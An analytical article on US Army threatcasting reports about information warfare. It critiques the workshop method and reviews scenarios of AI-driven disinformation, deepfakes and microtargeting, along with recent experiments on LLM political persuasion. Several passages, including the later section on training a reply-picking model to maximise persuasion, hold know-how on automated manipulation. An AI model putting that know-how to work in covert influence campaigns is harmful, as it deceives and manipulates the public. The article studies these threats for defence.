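# The Army Cyber Institute's threatcasting reports on information warfare

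## How a threatcasting workshop produces its findings

Threatcasting is a workshop method for imagining threats about ten years ahead and working back to what people could do about them now. Small groups of soldiers, officials, academics and company staff each invent a story about one person who runs into a threat, then list steps that might prevent it, reduce its harm or help people recover. Since 2016 the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, and Arizona State University have applied the method to a range of subjects, including information warfare, which is roughly the use and management of information to gain an advantage over an opponent. Johnson, Draudt and colleagues note in *Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict* that the US government has no official definition of the term.

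The organisers treat the fictional stories as research material and draw findings and recommendations from them.

### The institute, the lab and the studies

The Army Cyber Institute calls itself the Army's think tank for cyber warfare. It works with the Threatcasting Lab, which Arizona State set up to host the workshops. The institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) announced a programme of two workshops a year for five years. The futurist Brian David Johnson directs the lab, created the method, and wrote or co-wrote the reports discussed here. Natalie Vanatta of the institute co-wrote the main method papers with him.

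The first workshop took place at West Point in August 2016, where 25 people looked ahead to 2026 and considered cyber threats in general (Johnson, *A Widening Attack Plain*). In 2017, a group of 47 met in Tempe, Arizona, to discuss artificial intelligence, covert intelligence gathering and the growing complexity of code. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) uses that session, with a scenario set in 2027, to explain the method.

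Work on information warfare proper began in 2019, when more than forty people spent two days in Tempe on "weaponized narrative" and wrote 24 threat futures, the lab's term for a single scenario. The target year was 2029. Johnson, in *Information Disorder Machines*, reports the results. His title refers to largely automated systems that would fit manipulative messages to each person while working on a mass scale. (The process diagram in his report still has 2017 as its starting year, which can mislead anyone trying to date it. The title page gives 2019.)

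Two more workshops built on this one. One narrowed the subject to the Army's concept for operations in 2028. The other, at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, focused on what the Department of Defense could do about two merged scenarios. Johnson, Draudt and colleagues drew on all three workshops for their report, which lists thirteen participants and sets its stories in 2030. *Microtargeting Unmasked*, on the use of personal data to reach chosen individuals, followed in 2023.

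### From expert talks to clustered workbooks

Before the workshop, the organisers choose themes by asking senior leaders in the field, and prominent thinkers outside it, what "keeps them up at night" or what nobody seems to be working on. Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, call this phase zero. Experts then record ten- to fifteen-minute talks. For the 2019 workshop, Benjamin Decker, who runs a digital investigations firm, spoke about how disinformation moves between platforms. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, discussed confirmation bias with David Bray, his colleague at the People-Centered Internet coalition. The consultant R. Bradley Snyder described the generation born after the mid-1990s.

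Phase one is research synthesis. Participants work in groups of three or four, which stay together throughout. Everyone watches all the talks, and each group takes notes on one. For every point worth keeping, the group writes down what it might imply for the future, whether good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. The organisers then merge the notes into a numbered list for each speaker, such as the 44 points from Snyder's talk.

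In phase two, futurecasting, the groups roll twenty-sided dice to draw one point from each list, and must imagine a future shaped by those points. Johnson says they use dice because people left to choose often pick "easy" points that fit the future they already expect. The dice can also produce many combinations, about 9.4 million at the 2017 workshop, where each of the six lists held between 10 and 20 points. Forty-seven people in groups of three or four can try only a handful of them.

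The ten-year horizon has a similar purpose. Vanatta and Johnson point out that ten years is longer than most political administrations, most chief executives' tenures and nearly any project a participant is working on, so people have less reason to defend current plans. Yet ten years is close enough that the technology need not come "straight from the pages of a science fiction novel".

Each group now invents a person and decides where that person lives and what family and job they have. Using a worksheet, the group describes how the person first encounters the threat, what they will fail to understand until later, and what the wider effects might be. The group then takes the adversary's point of view and works out what obstacles the adversary faces, who pays, which technology already exists, and which still has to be developed. Moderators, usually trained futurists, go from table to table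 questioning whether the story is plausible. The group produces the outline of a science fiction prototype, a short story or comic meant to make a possible threat concrete.

In phase three, called backcasting, groups start from the imagined future and work back to the present, listing gates and flags. A gate is an action within the defenders' control that could disrupt the threat, reduce its effects or help people recover. A flag is an event outside their control which signals that the threat future may be under way. Vanatta and Johnson add in their 2020 chapter that a flag has an irreversible effect on that future. Both reports from the 2019 project acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to monitor flags at scale. The groups finish with two sets of milestones, which in 2019 covered the next four years (to 2023) and the next eight (to 2027).

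The headline findings come from phase four, after the participants have gone home. The moderators read the workbooks, group similar futures, compare the groups with the expert talks, look for subjects that nobody covered, and write the report.

### From dice roll to published story: "There will be Blood"

The first threat future in *Information Disorder Machines* is a one-page story set in San Antonio in November 2028. Its source label, "Blue Chip 2", refers to the workbook that the Blue Chip group filled in on the second day, under the title "Professionalization of Rumor mongering".

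The group drew three data points. The first, from Snyder's list, was that millennials and Generation Z will make up 75 percent of the workforce. The second, from the list for Cerf and Bray, was that trust is important and that friends and social influencers are the most trusted. The third, from Decker's list, was that "weaponized paranoia" is a real threat. Decker did use the phrase about paranoia, but the workforce figure is not in the transcript of Snyder's talk. Another group wrote it down during note-taking. The figure is also number 40 on Snyder's list, too high to roll with a single twenty-sided die, and Johnson's account of the method gives no rule for longer lists.

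The group used this material to create two characters, a brother and sister named Harry and Hermione. Hermione was drawn in by far-right video bloggers when she was young, served in the military, and drove for Uber until driverless cars replaced human drivers. Harry was a lawyer who advised immigrants online until a government order banned legal immigration in 2026. Each belongs to a closed online community and receives a video there from an influencer with ties to Russia. Hermione's video is a deepfake, a fake video made with AI. It shows Democrats plotting to deputise immigrants and take guns from militias at polling stations. Harry's shows militiamen beating an immigrant woman who tried to vote. Both go to the polling station. A crowd mobs the militia, Hermione opens fire, and Harry is among the dead. Violence spreads to most states. In the group's scenario, Russia wants turmoil in America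 so that it can annex more of its former territories.

In the backcasting that followed, the group's gates included surveillance to identify state-backed influence operations, registration of foreign agents, education for parents and young people, and fact-checking, though the group noted that fact-checking is largely ineffective at present. Its flags included the closure of traditional news outlets and a rise in offline violence driven by influencers. The milestones for the first four years are fairly concrete, such as stricter Justice Department enforcement of the law on foreign agents, but the eight-year milestones mostly restate the goal of a "wholesale" reduction in foreign influence on US social media, less division, and a public that rejects disinformation.

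The published story is much shorter. It renames Hermione and Harry as Tammy and Diego, who are no longer related. It also drops the lost jobs, the immigration ban and the National Guard, and replaces Russia with an unnamed foreign state. In the story, both videos are revealed to be fakes three months after the shooting, "but by then nobody believed it or cared". The workbook calls only Hermione's video a deepfake. Harry's seems to show a real beating, with a false claim of mass detentions attached. That is a different problem for the defender, because a detector of faked video would not catch it.

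### What a threat future is evidence of

A story like this can show that a route to harm exists. The Blue Chip group's scenario needed only two videos, two trusted messengers and a polling station where armed people might plausibly turn up, with no hacked voting machine or invented science. Once someone has written the route down, others can ask what would interrupt it. The group noticed that limits on the US government's ability to address its own public are an obstacle for defenders. One scenario is enough to expose such a gap, and professional defenders are well placed to see it.

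The story cannot show how likely the event is, how often such things happen, or how strongly a fake video influences the people who watch it. The reports attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and the story form makes it easy for readers to supply the wrong ones. Adding a detail that could have turned out otherwise makes a story less probable, even though it also makes the story more vivid. If the San Antonio shooting needed five things to go wrong in turn, each with an even chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3 percent. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people, including professional forecasters, often rate a detailed scenario as more likely than a simpler event that is part of it.

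Recurrence across the 24 futures is a poor substitute for probability. Johnson leans towards treating it as one when he reports that in every threat future the machines exploit people's fears and prejudices, and that every scenario included some means of communication. Everyone in the room had come to discuss weaponised narrative, had watched the same three talks, and was filling in a worksheet that asked which technologies would enable the threat. Their agreement is therefore largely a result of the instructions, and is weak evidence about 2029.

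The choice of people adds to the difficulty. Leaders in the field help to set the themes, and Vanatta and Johnson say that organisers can restrict the scenarios' characters and places according to "context and client need". The organisers also pick the participants. Of the 25 people named in the 2016 report, 13 worked for the Army Cyber Institute, which commissioned the exercise. The 2019 list includes Matt Chessen, whose 2017 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, predicted AI systems that tailor propaganda to individual personalities. Johnson cites that report at length to explain what an information disorder machine is, so the workshop may have refined the idea but is hardly independent confirmation of it.

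Dice are meant to counter this sort of bias, but they do so only in part because each group still chooses how to interpret the data points it rolls. Some groups also didn't follow the procedure. On the first day, the Blue Chip group left its gates, flags and milestones blank. On the second day, the Green Pawn group typed rows of question marks and exclamation marks in place of its three data points and continued with the Iowa farmer it had invented the day before. Her story became one of the five that Johnson published.

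The clustering is harder to assess. Johnson describes "multiple clustering and aggregation exercises" but no coding rules, no second team sorting the same workbooks, and no measure of agreement between readers. He does print the workbooks unedited, including spelling mistakes, so an outsider could redo the sorting, though nothing in the reports suggests that anyone has.

The reports also show signs of haste. Johnson and colleagues describe the RAND Corporation's 1996 study *Strategic Information Warfare* as recent work, and one of their footnotes is an unfilled placeholder for a citation. A second-day workbook in the 2019 appendix concerns rumours during a "Corona outbreak" after the first US case, but the first confirmed US case of COVID-19 came in January 2020. The workbook is undated, and another second-day workbook with the same group label appears earlier in the appendix. It may be a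 later addition, or a coincidence, since coronaviruses were known well before 2019. It should not count as a successful forecast until someone establishes when the group wrote it.

Vanatta and Johnson answer much of this by saying that they are not forecasting. They describe their tools as exploratory, meant to prepare for outcomes that are "difficult to imagine and impossible to predict". They quote Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, who told West Point cadets in 2011 that in predicting its next engagement since Vietnam, the military had "never once gotten it right". If prediction fails that reliably, it is sensible to spend two days rehearsing a range of possibilities. Johnson had already written in the 2016 report that "no single future is correct" and that the value lies in the aggregate.

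This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to mark the scenarios right or wrong. It is less help to an official who has to decide whether to spend a budget on preparing for faked videos at polling stations or for something else. That official needs at least a rough idea of which threat is likelier and which would do more damage. The reports also do not always keep to this position. *Information Disorder Machines*, for example, predicts in its summary that new technologies "will enable adversaries" to mechanise the manipulation of Americans in the coming decade.

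## The scenarios: automated disinformation, faked video and personal targeting

The first workshop, in 2016, was mostly about deceiving machines. In his report on it, Johnson used the term "War on Reality" for attacks that feed false data to automated systems, which act on the data because nothing verifies it. He gave a real example from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that a bombing at the White House had injured President Obama. The Standard & Poor's 500 share index fell about 1 percent, losing $136 billion in value, but soon recovered. Johnson also expected attackers to single out individuals through social media, but wrote only a few lines about this.

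The target in Johnson's comic *Engineering a Traitor* (second edition, 2018) is one person, an Army engineer named Captain Jake Roberts. For a year an unseen AI nudges him towards a breaking point while his field office bullies and excludes him, until he no longer trusts his commanding officer. He then connects a small device to a smart building's maintenance system. A missile attack on Houston goes undetected, thousands of people die, and Roberts is convicted as a traitor. To do this in reality, an adversary would have to know which nudges work on the particular person it is targeting.

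### How an information disorder machine would work

In *Information Disorder Machines*, Johnson drew on the 2019 workshop's 24 threat futures to describe a machine that would tailor messages to individuals. It would infer a person's fears and prejudices from their social media posts, purchases, calendar, movements, and activity at home and in civic life. It would then send a message fitted to those fears and prejudices, track how the person's data changed, and adjust the next message. The operator would only have to choose a group or a region.

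In 2019, advertisers could already track individuals, but they chose from advertisements prepared in advance. Johnson lists the ability to generate a personalized advertisement in real time as a later warning sign. Language models have since made this possible.

The adjustment is harder to picture. A shop can count clicks and sales within hours and drop an advertisement that fails. An adversary trying to start a riot would rarely succeed, if ever, so it would have to rely on something easier to count, such as shares or angry comments, which may have little to do with whether anyone riots. Johnson's description leaves open what the machine would measure.

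Much of the design comes from Matt Chessen's 2017 report. Chessen called such machine-driven communication tools "MADCOMs" and expected that within a few years they would distract and intimidate people as well as persuade them. Johnson also cites the shortwave station that Joseph Goebbels used to send Nazi propaganda abroad. Everyone in range heard the same broadcast. Johnson says the new development is the ability to tailor the message to each listener while still reaching a mass audience.

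He also borrows a distinction from a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. Misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm, disinformation is false and meant to harm, and malinformation is true and meant to harm. One of the published stories, "The Worst of Ourselves", combines disinformation and malinformation. In Atlanta in September 2028, a fake video of a botched late abortion draws a crowd to Dr Connie Dunne's clinic. Someone has also published her family's bank, tax and medical records, which are real, so a fact-checker could not rebut them as they could the video. A protester breaks her car window with a crowbar.

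"A Family Affair" is about Lilly Smythe, the Iowa farmer from the group that ignored its dice. A company called SCO Holdings, secretly backed by a foreign state, wants her land and her methods of analysing soybean data. It manipulates her husband's feeds and puts him in touch with another woman, and he steals the farm's algorithms. The company turns the town against Lilly, then uses online games to target her 13-year-old son. In "New Texas Rising", many local disputes bring Texas close to voting to leave the United States, and hardly anyone notices a foreign operation in South America.

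Johnson's most useful finding is that the groups imagined corporations, political parties and special interest groups using information disorder machines, often legally, as well as hostile states and extremists. In "The Authenticity Revolution" the user is a government that surrounds its own citizens with fakes, and a woman named Zhang starts a revolt by going offline for a weekend. Other futures had no adversary. Johnson concludes that any defence against the machines would affect businesses and hostile states equally, and that the word "adversary" is no longer adequate. This is a problem for an army, whose powers depend on identifying an enemy. It also leaves the concept poorly defined, because if lawful advertising can count as an information disorder machine, only the harm it does distinguishes it from other advertising, and Johnson doesn't say how much harm is enough.

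Johnson also reports that in every scenario technology was a "catalyst" that worsened existing social divisions. That fits the Texas and Atlanta scenarios well enough, but it fits the Smythes' badly, since the company appears to break up a working marriage and a friendly town. Johnson himself writes elsewhere that the machines are meant to make people do things they normally would not. Experiments are needed to determine whether targeted messages can do more than inflame existing opinions, since the 24 stories are based on assumptions about this.

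### Five threats, a mob and two soldiers

Johnson and colleagues included the machines again in *Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict*, this time with soldiers and allies as targets as well as civilians. They sorted their material into five threats.

| Threat | What the workshops imagined | An example from the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative facts become alternative realities | Tailored, immersive content is all that some people see, and they take it for the world | Denver holds an election on time after the president moves to delay it |
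| Psychological targeting | Attackers exploit the beliefs of a culture, a chosen individual or a whole country | A woman sinks a Japanese ship that she thinks is Russian |
| Divisiveness creates political localism | Attacks in small areas escape early notice and turn states against the federal government | Closed information circles lead to talk of secession |
| Domestic strife leads to international vulnerabilities | Polarisation slows American decisions while adversaries pursue their aims abroad | A plague spreads through social media streams |
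| Breaking the bio/digital divide | Attackers reach people through chips in their bodies | The same plague |

The report cites only one workbook, the same one, for both the fourth and fifth threats. That workbook became the story "Patient 00110000", in which a flight attendant with an implanted chip learns from a team in hazmat suits that she has carried a "BioChip Plague" from city to city. One of the team shouts that plastic sheeting is useless because the disease is digital. The repeated citation may be a copying error. If it isn't, the fourth threat rests on one story about infected implants. Malware in implants would be dangerous, but it is a computer security problem, and an attacker could cause it without changing anyone's mind.

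The scenarios add two new kinds of threat actor. "Information oligarchs" are businesses that control data, content and access to them, and put profit ahead of the public's right to know. "Elected vigilantes" are governments that adopt the methods of hackers and criminals in the name of public safety, and so leave behind tools that others can misuse.

Much of this is linked by reflexive control, a Soviet concept that means feeding an opponent prepared information so that he freely makes the decision you want. An anonymous specialist on Russian warfare gave the participants a clear example. A fake electronic intercept suggests that troops are massing in one sector, the opponent rushes forces there, and the real attack comes elsewhere. The deceiver has one decision in mind and can see whether the opponent makes it. The same speaker treated "disorganisation", or wrecking an opponent's ability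 to organise, as a separate concept. Johnson and colleagues conflate the two when they describe attempts to "sow chaos" as reflexive control, since someone who starts a riot without caring how it ends has not steered anybody to a predetermined decision.

"Invisible Force", their first story, falls somewhere between the two. In North Africa in 2030, two local men named Mamane and Theodor watch videos of United Nations troops, mostly American, destroying holy sites. They have also seen a claim that aid workers are injecting children with cancer. A mob gathers outside the base. Inside, Major Diego Garcia, an intelligence officer, knows the footage is fake because his software shows the contest between "their code and our code". A rocket kills him and two colleagues. Back in Maryland, a podcaster with more than a million listeners a week uses the reports to ask why America is still involved with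 the UN.

In this story, the videos are correctly detected as fake, but that doesn't save the major, because the people who need to hear it are outside the fence and have no reason to believe him. The published version also leaves out a motive, which the authors' note on the underlying workbook describes as sowing discontent to open up business.

*Invisible Force* (Cole and Singer, 2020) turned the story into a graphic novel. August Cole had also helped to shape the material behind it as one of the project's expert speakers. The setting is now a refugee camp in Atropia, an invented European country, during an outbreak of disease. According to Army Times, the hostile state of Donovia spreads a rumour that the vaccines are poisoned, then hacks the refrigerated vans and warms them until the vaccines spoil. The rumour is still false, but refugees can now find vaccine that really has gone bad,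 and an official who says that nothing is wrong with it will be proved wrong. Jessica Dawson, an Army Cyber Institute researcher who advised on the comic, told Army Times that deepfakes good enough to fool the national security apparatus would take time to develop, but that people were already manipulating reality in plenty of ways without them.

The target is much smaller in "Across a Dark Chasm". For weeks, somebody has been feeding different versions of events to Sergeant Joe Gilbert and Antoni, his local training partner and former friend, at a training area in Eastern Europe. Neither man knows it. A fellow American tells Joe that Antoni threatened in a bar the night before to drive the Americans out. Late that night, Antoni confronts Joe with his hand over his pistol because he has seen posts saying that Joe is sleeping with his sister, whom Joe has never met. When Joe brings up the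 bar, Antoni replies that he doesn't drink. They hear sirens heading to a fight at the bar.

This scenario is one of the more believable because it needs no mass audience and very little technology. It depends on each man seeing things that the other doesn't. An advertising executive who spoke to the participants proposed a rule against this, that "all advertising must have witnesses". The plot is also fragile. It works only because Joe and Antoni have stopped talking, and they would quickly expose it if they compared phones.

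### Three domains and a "quantum" war

Johnson and colleagues sort such cases using a diagram adapted from two Air Force researchers. The physical domain covers devices, networks and armed force, the information domain covers data and software, and the social/cognitive domain covers what people think and how they behave together. (The summary calls the second domain "digital", and the diagram splits the third in two.) Johnson and colleagues expect attacks to cross all three domains quickly. In the vaccine scenario, for example, hackers alter data, the altered data cause the vaccines to spoil, and the spoiled vaccines change what people believe. A commander's staff could use the framework as a checklist, for instance to make sure that whoever guards the vans' software is in touch with whoever is monitoring the rumours. They could not use it to estimate which attack is likely, or how much harm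 in one domain will carry over into the next.

The report also argues that the US military saw itself in the twentieth century as either at war or at peace, but that a nation can now be in both states at once, depending on the observer and the context. It compares this to a computer system that is both secure and hacked, depending on who investigates it, and argues that soldiers need a "quantum" view of conflict.

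Quantum superposition is a poor analogy for an undetected hack. On the usual account, a particle in a superposition has no single definite value until someone measures it, and physicists can distinguish this from mere ignorance of the value. A computer that intruders have entered unnoticed is already hacked, even though its owner believes otherwise.

Without the physics, the argument is that hostile acts take place below the threshold of open war and that the two sides may disagree about whether they are at war. The second point is useful, because a government that mistakes a long campaign for a peacetime nuisance may respond too late. But neither point is new. The American diplomat George Kennan complained in 1948 that his country was too attached to a sharp line between war and peace. The Army's concept for 2028, which one of the workshops set out to support, already divides operations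 into competition, conflict and a return to competition. And the favourite example given of the new warfare is a Soviet idea, which is hard to reconcile with a twentieth century in which countries were simply at war or at peace. The word "quantum" adds nothing to what officers already meant by hostile acts short of war, and it doesn't help a commander decide whether the law allows a forceful response today.

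### Reaching powerful people through those around them

By 2022 the workshops had shifted their focus from populations to individuals. *Microtargeting Unmasked*, by Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, examines how adversaries might use personal data against soldiers, police and political leaders over the following decade. The US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute jointly sponsored the work. Participants met for two days at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2022 and wrote more than 30 scenarios over three rounds. Nine of the 22 listed participants worked for the Secret Service.

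The analysts sorted the scenarios by target and found that adversaries will attack "high-value individuals" in government and the military, recruit from vulnerable groups, wear down soldiers and federal staff, and target leading figures in business and finance. Three of these four findings largely repeat the research questions, which had already named the military, the country's leaders and the economy, so the main addition is the finding about vulnerable groups.

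The scenarios do contribute examples of how attackers could reach a target indirectly. In "Silent Virus, Escalating Crisis", attackers reach the president through the White House physician's teenage daughter, an online influencer whose followers are nearly all bots. They make her follower count collapse, then offer her a chance to win the followers back by reviewing a perfume. The spray carries a virus keyed to the president's DNA, and her father takes it into the Oval Office. In "Scandal at the Bank", state-backed hackers ruin a bank chairman's wife with faked audio and video until she kills herself, which ends her husband's political career and his control of the bank's assets.

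The virus is the least convincing part of the first story, and the plot doesn't need it. A teenager who badly wants her audience back and lives with someone who sees the president is a weakness that bodyguards don't protect against. Lindsay and colleagues therefore broaden "high-value individual" to include anyone valuable for being close to the real target. They admit that defenders may not be able to identify such people until after an attack. A protective service can't guard everyone close to a target, so the finding is alarming and hard to use.

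In "Rescue the Children!", attackers search the users of a conspiracy app for a suitable witness and choose a former warehouse worker with implants in his eyes and nervous system. They use the implants to show him a faked scene of police abducting a child. He shares the recording in good faith, and armed believers converge on a G7 summit. The authors connect this with "stochastic terrorism", in which someone spreads messages likely to provoke violence without knowing who will commit it.

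Not every scenario fits its heading. "Private Jane's Secrets" appears under attacks on the fighting force, but the culprit is the chaplain of Jane's own unit, who makes videos from footage of her counselling sessions and sells them online. Jane plans to kill herself in the armory on a livestream, and her whole unit is then temporarily unfit to serve. The summary includes no foreign enemy or targeted message. Lindsay and colleagues define microtargeting as using personal data to create highly specific messages, but their stories also include identity theft, blackmail and biological attack, and a defence against one of these may not work against the others.

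Their term "transitive data" is similarly loose. They borrow it from mathematics, where if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, A must be greater than C. They mean that separate sets of data, once linked, can reveal things that none of them shows alone, as when a few Facebook "likes" predict someone's politics. That is true and important, but inferences from linked data lack the certainty of the mathematical relation and may be wrong about any particular person. They are similarly confident about persuasion. They write that microtargeting "has proven highly effective", but soon afterwards concede that people still argue over whether Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested Facebook data for political campaigns, had much effect on voters.

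In one of the outliers, which needs hardly any personal data, someone hacks a school's public address system to announce a gunman, places faked emergency calls, and posts as the victims. Lindsay and colleagues aren't sure that this counts as microtargeting, but note that most of the technology already existed in 2023. A later workshop, in October 2023, dealt little with influence. In *Cyber Competition in the Indo-Pacific Gray Zone 2035*, Lentz, Brown and colleagues (2024) used 25 scenarios from it to examine how America and its partners should organise their cyber defences against China.

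### Commercial data as a military weakness

Dawson sets out the argument behind much of this work in her introduction to *Hidden Stratagem*, a 2023 comic from the Army Cyber Institute. Technology companies offer free services in return for personal data, which they use to target advertising. Soldiers and their families use these services too. An adversary can therefore use this existing market, which the law barely restrains, to find a missile operator to blackmail or reach an influential senior officer. Dawson concludes that "domestic digital privacy is a national security issue" and that the Department of Defense should treat it as one.

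The argument's claim that commercial data can expose people and units is stronger than its claim that adversaries can use the data to change what officers decide, because only the second depends on how well targeted persuasion works. Maggie Smith and Nick Starck, two Army majors whose essay appears in the comic, recall that on the night Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis spotted the advance as a traffic jam on Google Maps. They add that the exposure begins at home, long before a deployment, so a ban on fitness trackers in war zones comes too late. Dawson blames Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act for leaving the companies unregulated, but that law mainly protects them from liability for what their users post. Congress could restrict the trade in personal data without changing Section 230.

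The comic combines both parts in one plot. An agent explains to an executive at Periodic, a giant data company, how his side used Periodic's systems to wreck a deep-sea mining venture run by a firm called ARN. A politician turns against the project after his children, who have been steered towards a protest movement, show him slanted news. A lonely security guard meets a woman through a dating app and lets her through the gate. An intelligence officer whose grandfather died at Chernobyl leaks papers about a lost nuclear submarine, sure that she is warning the public.

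None of these steps uses a deepfake, and the most plausible one involves no falsehood. Gregory Simon is the only engineer who understands ARN's old control system. His daughter loves horses, so the attackers make sure he sees posts about her friends visiting a fine European stable. Then a headhunter offers him a real job at more than twice his salary, and he takes it. For years he had asked ARN to let him train other engineers on the old code, but the company said it was too expensive.

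## What experiments and observed campaigns show about the scenarios

The information disorder machine depends on the claim that software can change minds on a mass scale by tailoring its message to each person. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people and found that conversations with AI models do shift political opinions, but that tailoring the argument to the individual adds very little.

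### Persuasion by conversation

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points further than a control group towards the position the model argued for. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

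Views of candidates moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support shifted by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view. As Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which the target of a covert operation would not know.

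Newer models have also persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested arguments for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents. Support rose by 20 points after a chat and by 13.5 after a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The comparison is uneven because the typical chat lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. None of the four commercial models refused to argue the side it was given.

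Distrust of a chatbot makes it less persuasive but doesn't eliminate its effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. Warning participants beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's effect on their beliefs by 28 percent.

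Most of the workshop scenarios involve posts and videos, not conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages from AI also change attitudes, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. However, it is hard to get people to talk to a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that an advertisement for a political chatbot, shown to 8,253 users of Meta's platforms, led to only 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, a rate below 1 percent.

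### What tailoring adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained models on conversations labelled with those opinions and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also built a second model that used the same data to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, about a twentieth of the typical effect, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to fill its argument with facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

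Many of those facts were wrong. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are false.

Other research on tailoring is limited, and its results are mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested tailoring with language models, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes the gains reported in earlier work, compared with a good general message, as modest. Little had changed by November 2026, according to the literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026).

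The result most often cited on the other side comes from a 2025 study of 900 participants by Salvi and colleagues. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a success rate of 64.4 percent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 percent higher than a human's. (These are the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of about 1.81 to 1.) But the humans in that comparison had no personal data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of using GPT-4.

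Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones in both studies, and correctly tailored appeals did better than general ones in only one. An adversary with an inaccurate profile of its targets might therefore do better with general messages.

On this evidence, an information disorder machine that argued the same case to everyone would be nearly as dangerous as one that tailored its messages. That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers knew far less about their participants than the imagined machine would know about its targets. Conversation is also a form of tailoring, since a model with no profile of a person still answers that person's objections.

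The experiments also don't test the use of data to choose a target, which the better scenarios depend on. In *Hidden Stratagem*, for example, the attackers first had to find the right engineer. A researcher who assigns people to groups at random cannot measure how much finding the right person helps the attackers.

Johnson didn't specify what the machine would measure in order to improve, and the reply-picking model offers a partial answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations, in which people had reported their opinions before and after, to train a version without personal data. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. The researchers paid survey participants, and an adversary could do the same under a false name, then use the trained system on victims it couldn't ask to fill in a questionnaire.

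### From opinions to actions

The scenarios end in shootings, thefts and sabotage, so experiments that measure only opinions test them only in part. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses, after talking to an AI for about seven minutes. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had discussed something neutral.

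The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. There was no significant correlation between opinion change and signatures, although with only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, the researchers could have detected only a strong one. If the result holds, much of the research on persuasion is a poor guide to what people will do.

Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, which shows that AI can do more than inflame views people already hold. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. This fits Johnson's description of technology as a "catalyst" for existing divisions, as well as the example of Hermione in the San Antonio workbook, who already held extreme views. But a petition takes a minute to sign and carries almost no risk, and nobody has shown that a short conversation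 can produce anything like the violence in the scenarios.

### Telling real from fake

Johnson and colleagues wrote that "people are often better at verifying truth with their own senses" than detection software is, but warned that those senses are easily tricked. Evidence since then supports the warning more than the claim. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers, covering 86,155 participants, and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, with a margin of error that included the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 62 percent for audio, 57 for video and 53 for still images. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, and most of the fakes came from older tools, so people probably do worse in daily life now.

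The same report recommended teams of people and machines, saying they could be more accurate than either alone. Groh and colleagues (2022) tested this with 15,016 participants in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds*. People and the leading detection software were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, and people who could see the software's verdict outperformed both. When the software was wrong, however, seeing its verdict often made people less accurate. An adversary who knows which detector an army uses could design a fake to pass it, and the operator would then trust the fake more.

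A convincing deepfake is not necessarily more harmful than a written lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfake videos of invented political scandals convinced nearly half of the Americans who were shown them, but that text and audio versions were just as convincing. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, a forecast looking ahead to 2033, likewise predicts that deepfakes, fake news and propaganda will have a smaller overall impact than people first assumed. It treats generated content aimed at computer systems as the greater concern.

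### What real campaigns have automated

Foreign information operations against Americans are common. *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025) describes one for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. That supports the workshops' idea that attackers would work locally, though a search for one case per state cannot show how much of the activity is local. Air Force Times reports in *Disinformation creates 'precarious year for democracy,' experts warn* that state-backed campaigns targeted troops and veterans during the two presidential elections before 2024.

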